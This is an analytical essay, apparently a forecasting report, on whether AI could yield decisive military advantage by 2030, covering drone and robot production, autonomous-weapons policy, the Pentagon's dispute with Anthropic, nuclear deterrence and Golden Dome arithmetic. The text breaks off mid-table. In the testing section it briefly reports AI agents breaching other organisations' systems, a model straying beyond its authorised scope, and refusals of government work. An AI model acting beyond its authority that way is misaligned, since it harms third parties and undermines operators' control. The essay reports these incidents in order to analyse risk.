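The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. Most are arms and other machines that do a limited range of jobs. Humanoid robots could in principle take over a wider range of factory work, but they are much rarer. Market researchers' estimates for 2025 ranged from about 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids.

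The table shows what would happen if manufacturers made 15,000 humanoids in 2025 and then doubled or tripled output every year. The total stops at the end of 2029, because robots made during 2030 would have little time to build weapons before the deadline.

| | Output doubles each year | Output triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2026 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Made in 2029 | 240,000 | 1.2 million |
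| Total made, 2025–2029 | 465,000 | 1.8 million |

American manufacturers alone employ more than 12 million people, so even 1.8 million robots, spread across every industry in the world, would add only modestly to the workforce unless each did the work of several people. Governments could send a large share of the robots to weapons factories, but the robots would first have to be good enough to work there.

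Robots also wouldn't relieve the worst shortages. At Tobyhanna, replacing every operator on the motor line would free at most 15 people. The Army needed specialised machinery, and in 2025 key equipment for its drone plans took eight months to arrive. A humanoid robot contains dozens of motors, many with rare-earth magnets, and a large battery, so a rapid expansion of robot production would at first compete with drones for those parts.

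Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI directs human workers, looks more useful before 2030. An AI could help find permitted suppliers, design a motor that uses less rare-earth material, or work out why a new production line keeps making defective parts. That could help new component factories reach full production sooner.

### Larger drones and more autonomy

Anduril's factory in Ohio is a better test of whether companies can mass-produce more sophisticated weapons. It finished its first Fury, a drone designed to fly alongside fighter jets, in July 2026, about four months after production began (Shillcock, 2026, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*). By 19 October the factory had just over 300 employees (J News Network, 2026, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*), less than a tenth of the more than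 4,000 the company plans (Primary Ignition, 2026, *Anduril Bets $6.6 Billion on Virginia-Class Submarine Production*).

An early start to production therefore doesn't mean early mass production. In October the factory was still building toward full output, according to American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program*. It could reach full output by the end of 2030, since Anduril has three or four years until then and Ford needed roughly that long at Willow Run. Anduril's next large plant, in Baltimore, will make submarine parts but won't start production until 2030.

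Price also limits the numbers. The Pentagon expects drones of the Fury's type to cost about $20 million each once companies make them at scale, the same as 4,000 of the first Drone Dominance drones. The entire $17 billion it wants for uncrewed systems would buy 850 Fury-type drones. Smaller weapons with some autonomy are cheaper but still scarce. AeroVironment aims to produce 400 Switchblades a month at its new Utah factory next year, or 4,800 a year.

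The quickest way to make autonomous weapons in large numbers would probably be to upgrade cheap drones that factories already produce. Ukraine's $300 guidance modules don't make a drone autonomous in this sense, because a person still selects the target. If a later module could select targets reliably, fitting it to one in ten of the FPV drones that Metz expects Ukraine to make in 2026 would produce 600,000 to 700,000 autonomous weapons a year. Ukraine would need enough processors, but not a new drone factory.

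## Whether armed forces will let the weapons act without a human

An army could buy half a million cheap drones fitted with targeting modules and still require a person to approve every strike. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons stops an army from dropping that requirement, and American policy doesn't forbid it either. The main restraints are armies' own reviews, testing and doubts about whether the software works. These restraints are weakest for interceptors, which usually destroy machines rather than people.

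### What the American directive requires

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must put it through a demanding senior review or show that it qualifies for an exemption.

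Under the 2023 text, senior officials review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those systems engage only objects such as missiles and drones. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, if the military need is urgent.

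Weapons in every category must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea has seconds to act and is unlikely to hit a civilian, so a human decision to switch it on may be enough. A drone that hunts lorries in a town might need a person to look at each lorry.

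The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also open to interpretation, because an operator may select a group of targets instead of a single one. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. A permissive commander could call the drones semi-autonomous, while a strict one could say they had become autonomous and needed senior review.

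Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has not said so directly. The Pentagon is also reportedly developing weapons that could become fully autonomous, such as armed jet skis. A forecast about American autonomous weapons could therefore be hard to verify even after 2030.

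The Pentagon's update of the directive was due by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. There appear to be no public reports that the Pentagon issued the new version or missed the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. A broader definition of a target group could exempt many weapons that now need senior review, so it might matter more by 2030 than new wording on human judgment. Congress could tighten the rules instead. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed regulation of military AI and autonomous weapons.

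### The "AI-first" strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force throughout the department. Hegseth told the armed forces to "accelerate like hell", according to The Indian Express. The strategy itself forecasts a slower change, with AI redefining military affairs over the next decade. It also left Directive 3000.09 in place, which Steckler describes as one of the few Biden-era AI policies that the Trump administration has not rescinded.

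An organisation can weaken oversight without changing its rules. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding. The staffing shortage is probably more worrying, because the division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions and the Pentagon told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the rest.

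The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier could limit how the military used its products. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better AI might remove. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

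Courts have disagreed about those declarations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

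The evidence for that fear was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the majority read the law as requiring only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable. Anthropic's intentions did not matter, according to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

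The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' defence work, but it may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

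Whoever wins, the case will probably have little effect on how many autonomous weapons exist in 2030. Small drones run narrow vision models rather than Claude, and the Pentagon has contracts with Anthropic's competitors. Horowitz and Kahn also think the dispute was partly a misunderstanding, because Anthropic's term "fully autonomous weapons" did not mean the same thing as the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". The ruling matters more as a warning to other suppliers, who now know they could lose their defence business if they refuse.

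### China, Russia and the United Nations

Two American officials told the New York Times, in the report carried by The Indian Express, that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own. The officials were anonymous and describing rivals, so their account warrants some caution.

China's public position sounds more careful. Its embassy in Washington called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, and in 2024 China and the United States made a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge doesn't cover drones. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone that its operator could recall would fall outside that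 definition, even if it chose its own targets. Russia has made no commitment comparable to the nuclear pledge.

A treaty is unlikely to restrain anyone by 2030. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

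The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block new rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's ban on blinding laser weapons came into force nearly three years after countries adopted it in 1995. Even if the experts produced a binding text and every country accepted it in late 2028, a similar wait would delay the new rules until the second half of 2031, and they would then apply only to countries that had joined.

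### How fast people can approve targets

Human review takes longer as the number of targets grows, and the number Maven can process in a day has reportedly risen from under 100 to 1,000 and then 5,000. If a person spent five minutes on each of 5,000 targets, the review would take about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts.

The five-minute figure is only an assumption. Pilots told Steckler they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Waiting time isn't the same as working time, but the range gives some idea of how much reviews can vary.

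| Targets a day | Eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each | At five minutes each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 342 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 10 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 52 | 625 |

The second row is the average number of targets that American forces struck each day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, when they hit more than 13,000. People have to review only the targets they intend to attack, not every target that Maven can process. At five minutes per target, four reviewers could have covered each day's strikes. Even 52 would be a small team for the American armed forces, though qualified commanders and military lawyers are harder to find than ordinary staff. Maven's capacity may also have fallen, because the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems.

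An army can add reviewers to handle more targets, so large numbers of targets don't force it to give up human approval. Short deadlines are a bigger problem, because extra reviewers can't make each review shorter. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 42 kilometres in five minutes. Patriot and Phalanx can already fire without a person approving each shot because there can be so little time to respond.

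An army could also keep a human reviewer but allow so little time that approval would mean very little. If Maven's output rose from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day and the Pentagon kept ten reviewers, they would have just under a minute for each target. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that some intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system suggested in Gaza. Israel's military disputed the report and said its analysts checked targets independently. If the report is right, an army can formally require human approval while software makes most of the decision.

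The war with Iran is less clear evidence. The American admiral in charge says his forces follow the law of armed conflict "to a T", but an airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. The military is investigating the strike, and it would be premature to blame AI or a hurried review before the investigators report.

Evidence that armies remove the human altogether comes mainly from places where communication fails. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find and attack targets when jamming cuts the link to its operator, who then can't approve its attacks. A 2021 UN report described the possible use in Libya of Turkish Kargu-2 drones, operating without a data link, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, some analysts consider this an early autonomous attack, but the manufacturer disputes that.

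Other armed forces have kept people involved even when they had the technology to do without them. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could adjust their flight and pick out targets after losing their signal, but operators still chose the final groups of targets. Steckler finds it hard to imagine that commanders will soon lose their authority to approve the use of force. He thinks a much larger and faster war, with few soldiers in the line of fire, could change that.

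Commanders may well keep their authority but use it earlier and more broadly. An officer could approve attacks on any tank within a given area for the next hour, instead of approving each attack separately. A single decision might cover 50 drones and would still involve real judgment, particularly if the officer knew that no civilians were nearby. But the drones would choose which tanks to attack, so they would be autonomous weapons.

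Armies would also need rules on whether an autonomous weapon can act in self-defence, and Steckler points out that none exist. Soldiers under attack can usually fire back without the normal approval. If commanders gave drones the same freedom, a mistaken sensor reading could start an exchange of fire that nobody had ordered.

### Testing and trust

American law requires realistic field tests before troops use a weapon in combat, and these can take years. Steckler cites the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but it was not ready for operations until 2019. A weapon that began the same seven-year process in December 2026 would finish in December 2033.

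Ukraine has shown that armed forces can approve cheap weapons much faster. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years on average before 2022, and now sometimes takes only two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This makes sense when failure usually means losing a cheap drone, but a drone that picks the wrong target can kill civilians or the army's own troops. Two weeks may also be too short to discover rare mistakes. If a drone attacked the wrong target once in every 1,000 missions, 100 test flights would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem.

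Ukraine's demand for drone pilots suggests that reliability is a bigger obstacle than permission. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, approves weapons quickly and already puts some AI on its drones, yet it trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Soldiers say that a pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective. At that rate, training 50,000 pilots takes 12,500 years of working time. A country short of soldiers would be unlikely to train so many pilots if software could do the job as well, and Steckler concludes that humans still outperform the available autonomous systems. The training figure is from 2025, though, and better software could quickly reduce the need for pilots.

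In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff and 80 per cent to the budget of the office that oversees its testing. Weapons might reach troops sooner as a result, but two former directors of the office warned that some would fail when it mattered most. The cuts could also slow the weapons' use, because a commander with little evidence that a weapon works may refuse to use it, as the warship captain off Yemen did with his AI update.

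The Pentagon's new plans put more weight on trials by troops. In October the officials preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command said that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the armed forces bought in larger numbers. They promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, but gave no date for the first operational tests. Their November memo says that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass new legislation, Vincent reports.

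AI developers gave commanders further reasons for caution in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These were general-purpose models working on computer networks, so the incidents are weak evidence about the small vision models that guide drones. They matter more for software that might plan an operation or direct hundreds of weapons at once. A commander would want to rule out both unauthorised actions like those of OpenAI's model and the refusals that the Pentagon feared from Claude. OpenAI's decision could also reassure a military customer, because the company found the problem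 before release.

Interceptors are likely to be the first weapons allowed to act without a human. On 28 September Hegseth told the armed forces to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a significant change creates a new risk, and officials must weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire. But many supervised interceptors that defend bases and ships are already exempt from senior review, and the case for letting weapons act faster than a person can is strongest for interceptors. They would still have to tell enemy drones from friendly aircraft, which is difficult even for people,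 and friendly fire is common on Ukraine's crowded front line.

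## Whether a lead in AI would decide a war or defeat nuclear deterrence

A country could field a million autonomous weapons by 2030 and still be unable to dictate terms to Russia or China, because either could respond to defeat by destroying that country's cities with nuclear weapons. A decisive strategic advantage has to work against nuclear powers too, so AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence as well as win battles for the forecast of dominance to come true.

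A smaller lead might still decide a limited war, if neither side thought the stakes were worth a nuclear exchange. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* looks at quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. AI could help either side of each competition. For instance, an army with better AI might find more targets, while its opponent used AI to make more convincing decoys.

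To take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, cut its leaders off from their weapons, intercept nearly every missile they fired, or combine these methods. Suppose the opponent has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the remaining 50. Five warheads still arrive. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a single one exploding over a major American city could kill a million people. Even a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all 50.

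A combination is still far more plausible than a perfect shield, but the attacker would get only one attempt and could never rehearse it against the real opponent.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The most concrete argument that AI could expose submarines is the undersea-sensing example from Pruet and colleagues, with its tenfold speed-up by 2030. They apply it to the US Navy's plan for 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last submarine was first deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected by the time that submarine retired.

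But the example places the effect in 2040. If the tenfold speed-up began on 1 January 2030, the field would make about ten years of ordinary progress by the end of that year. Someone would then have to build sensors based on that science and put enough of them in the ocean to follow every submarine at once.

Missing even one submarine would be disastrous for an attacker. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. If five such submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of finding each, it would have a 59 per cent chance of finding all five. In the other 41 per cent of cases, the opponent would keep at least one submarine and its roughly 100 warheads.

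Mobile launchers are probably more exposed, because satellites can photograph them and AI is already good at sorting through images. But a launcher can move after a satellite has seen it. A long-range missile might take half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep watching every launcher, through cloud and among decoys, until its weapons landed.

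Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI-based intelligence could make both submarines and launchers much easier to find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the opposing view of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these detection methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. AI might also make nuclear weapons easier to hide. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that RAND researchers have suggested advanced AI could produce "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy.

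Fearon's argument is strong for this decade, since the submarines are already at sea and an adversary would have to build new ways to find them. It is less reassuring about 2040, because countermeasures also take time to build and a navy can't easily replace a submarine it expects to stay hidden for decades.

### Disabling command systems

Of the ways AI might defeat nuclear deterrence, a cyberattack best fits a 2030 deadline because it needs no new factories. Amadori and colleagues include it among the capabilities that people who expect AI dominance have in mind, and say that advanced cyberweapons might completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could attack command centres and nuclear weapons especially quickly.

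The July breach of Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a company's network. A nuclear command system is presumably much harder to enter, and an attacker would have to disable every route for sending a launch order at the same moment, because a single working route could be enough for retaliation.

The attack could also cause the launch it was meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. A government that feared for its command system could automate these decisions years before anyone attacked it.

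Hacking is also a poor basis for threats. To persuade a rival that its missiles will not work, a country would have to give some proof, which the rival could use to repair the fault. If the country keeps its access secret, the rival will go on behaving as though its deterrent works. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that someone had compromised its systems, and that both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

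### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a national missile shield. In January 2025 Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome, whose most disputed part is a large number of space-based interceptors. These are satellites that would ram a ballistic missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while its engines are still burning. At that stage the missile is bright and easy to see, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. Once it does, the defender has to tell the warheads from the decoys as they drift through space together, a problem nobody has solved.

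The official plan for Golden Dome does not promise a shield against Russia or China by 2030. Its first stage, due by 2028, should deter a strike on American leaders or a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. This stage will rely heavily on weapons the Pentagon already owns. Lasers and other technology that isn't ready yet belong to a second stage, due in 2035.

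General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that does what Trump's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of the difference comes from the space-based interceptors. Defense One (2026) reports that without them the estimate would fall to $448 billion.

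| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | $185 billion | The official programme through 2035 |
| Congressional Budget Office | $1.2 trillion | 20 years, including 7,800 interceptors in space |
| Congressional Budget Office, alternative | $448 billion | The same system without interceptors in space |
| American Enterprise Institute | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion | A range of possible designs |

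The last row comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same institute, $3.6 trillion over 20 years, and up to $6 trillion for the interceptors alone if they had to stop almost everything. The estimates presumably describe different designs, since the government has said so little about what it means to build.

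Guetlein has told Congress that the technology for boost-phase interception exists, but he doesn't yet know whether it will work at scale or at an affordable price, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). He says the interceptors will not go into production if they are too expensive. Twelve companies won prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion, and flight demonstrations should begin in 2027. The Pentagon has since dropped several firms, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. The same report says Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, doubt that the country needs the project.

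### Why so many interceptors are out of reach

A satellite in low orbit can't stay above an enemy's missile fields. At any moment most of the constellation is over the ocean or some other part of the world, too far away to arrive before the missile's engines stop. If one interceptor in k is within reach when the missiles launch, a defender who wants one shot at each of n missiles fired together from the same area needs at least:

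n × k interceptors

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that the Congressional Budget Office's system has 7,800 interceptors so that about 20 will always be within reach, enough for two shots at each of 10 missiles. That makes k, the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach, about 390. According to Wilkins, the American Physical Society estimates a much higher requirement of 1,600 or more interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile.

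Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, show what determines the number. An interceptor flying at speed v can use only the time left between its own launch and the end of the missile's burn. If the missile burns for b seconds and the defender takes d seconds to detect it and fire, the interceptor's reach is:

r = v × (b − d)

For a rough value of k, suppose the interceptors are spread evenly over a globe of radius R. The share within reach is the area of a circle of radius r divided by the surface area of the globe, which gives:

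k = 4R² / r²

The Russian Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. An interceptor with a speed of 4 kilometres a second, which Stein and colleagues consider the most feasible, and a delay of 45 seconds has a reach of 564 kilometres, and k is about 510. The table uses their burn times for three missiles.

| Missile | Burn time | k with a 45-second delay | k with a 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
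| Hwasong-15 (North Korean, liquid fuel) | 289 seconds | 170 | 135 |
| Topol (Russian, solid fuel) | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 3,350 | 1,400 |

This model is cruder than the one Stein and colleagues use. It omits the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, which would raise k, and the option of leaving the far north and south undefended, which would lower it. The published values fall within the same broad range.

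The results are very sensitive to burn time, which earlier analysts have overestimated. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller assumed a defender would have 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18. Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burn for at most 264 seconds and that it releases most of its warheads within 360 seconds. With a 45-second delay, that correction alone triples k.

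AI could help most with the delay. Stein and colleagues think cutting it to 15 seconds would take a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. Against Topol, this cut would reduce k by about a third, but even an instant decision could not bring it below about 290. A delay that short would also leave people effectively no time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake.

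### What cheaper production would change

Robot factories could make a large constellation affordable. At a tenth of today's expected price, the interceptors in the Congressional Budget Office's system would cost roughly $70 billion to acquire, well within the official budget. The number of satellites is also conceivable, since SpaceX already has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit. Cheaper rockets would make little difference, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of the cost, according to TWZ.

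But cheaper production doesn't change k, so the attacker keeps an enormous advantage in numbers. For each missile the attacker adds to the same area, the defender has to add about 780 satellites to get two shots at it. At $22 million each, those satellites cost about $17 billion. They stay in orbit for only about five years, so replacing them costs another $3.4 billion a year.

If the missile cost $100 million (an illustrative price), each satellite would have to cost about $130,000 for the two sides to spend the same amount, roughly 1/170 of the current estimate. By Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole, costs halve after every three doublings of production, so reaching that price would take about 22 doublings. If the opponent also has robot factories, its missiles could get cheaper too.

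In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner suggested that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. That is roughly the right order of magnitude for today's missiles. If 390 interceptors must be in orbit to keep one within reach of a missile (k = 390), then 2,000 per missile would put about five within reach of each, which might be enough. To counter 100 missiles fired from one area, the defender would need 200,000 interceptor satellites, about 20 times as many as Starlink has.

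An opponent would see such a constellation going up and would have years to respond. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds by giving up some of their payload. For each of those missiles, a defender that could fire in 15 seconds would need 2,000 interceptors in orbit to have about one within reach. If it needed 45 seconds, the same number would put fewer than one within reach. An opponent could also attack the satellites, or switch to nuclear-armed cruise missiles or underwater drones, which boost-phase interceptors can't stop.

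Existing ground-based interceptors wouldn't make up the difference soon. The American Physical Society expects American defences to have low capability for the next 15 years, even against North Korea. According to War on the Rocks, there is no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Neither judgement allows for superintelligence, so someone who expects it in 2028 may give them less weight. But its arrival in 2028 would leave only about two years to put hundreds of thousands of satellites in orbit by 2030.

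### How rivals could keep up

A country must also keep its lead in AI long enough to turn it into a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If no single level gives a decisive advantage, the leader has to get many levels ahead before its rivals react.

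Some doubt that a lead in AI could decide a war or defeat nuclear deterrence, partly because rivals can steal the model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are at about level two or three, and only level five would withstand a top-priority operation by a capable state. Rivals can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training their own on its answers. A rival that stole a model would still need computing power to run it, and the United States has about seven times as much as China, so theft would help a rival copy the leader's methods more easily than match its pace.

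Rapid self-improvement might still let the leader gain several levels of capability while a thief was setting up the system it had stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility, provided that the gains don't soon diminish.

To deter an attack, a nuclear-armed country that trails in AI needs only to keep enough weapons safe to retaliate, which is easier than matching the leader. A country ten years behind in almost everything could still do this if a few of its submarines stayed hidden.

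### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that a lead could be decisive. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, they compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, whom the Aztecs could not withstand. They infer that any nuclear power would sabotage a rival's project rather than wait for it to succeed, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Because everyone knows this, they argue, the threat should deter any bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

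For this to work, rivals have to recognise a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it and accept the risk of doing so. A model that has begun to improve itself may be harder to spot than a missile on a launch pad, because its data centre may look from outside like any other busy one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a physical attack by a capable state would stop work at a particular data centre almost at once, and that nobody can currently prevent such an attack. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

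A country's threat to act against a rival is most credible just before the rival's lead in AI becomes decisive. Until then, the country can reasonably wait because its deterrent still works. Afterwards, it has nothing left to threaten with. If its leaders think the deterrent is about to fail, they have a reason to act first, even if doing so would normally be reckless.

Rendall and colleagues see this fear of being overtaken as a possible cause of war, and states have fought preventive wars against rising rivals before. They give good reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one: superintelligence remains theoretical, politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the rival's programme. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The risk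 would be greater in a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories, which China and the United States might fight over anyway.

### The argument against racing

If a decisive lead would be so valuable, a country may think it has to race no matter what its rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a game, in which higher numbers are better for the country choosing.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
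|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives a country the better result in both columns, even though both countries would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race raises the risk of nuclear war and of losing control of AI, so they lower the value of a race between two countries from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice, because it gives a country 1 rather than 0 if the other races, and 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back.

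Their doubts about the value of winning are more important. If winning alone is worth less than 3, because the winner couldn't dominate anyone and might not control its own AI, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does. Each country then needs good evidence that the other is holding back, which inspections might provide. The argument is weaker when a rival is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do in that case.

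### A decisive lead and the belief in one

Leaders will have to judge a rival's AI with very poor information. A state can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Leaders could therefore be wrong about whether a lead is decisive.

| | Rivals believe the lead is decisive | Rivals do not believe it |
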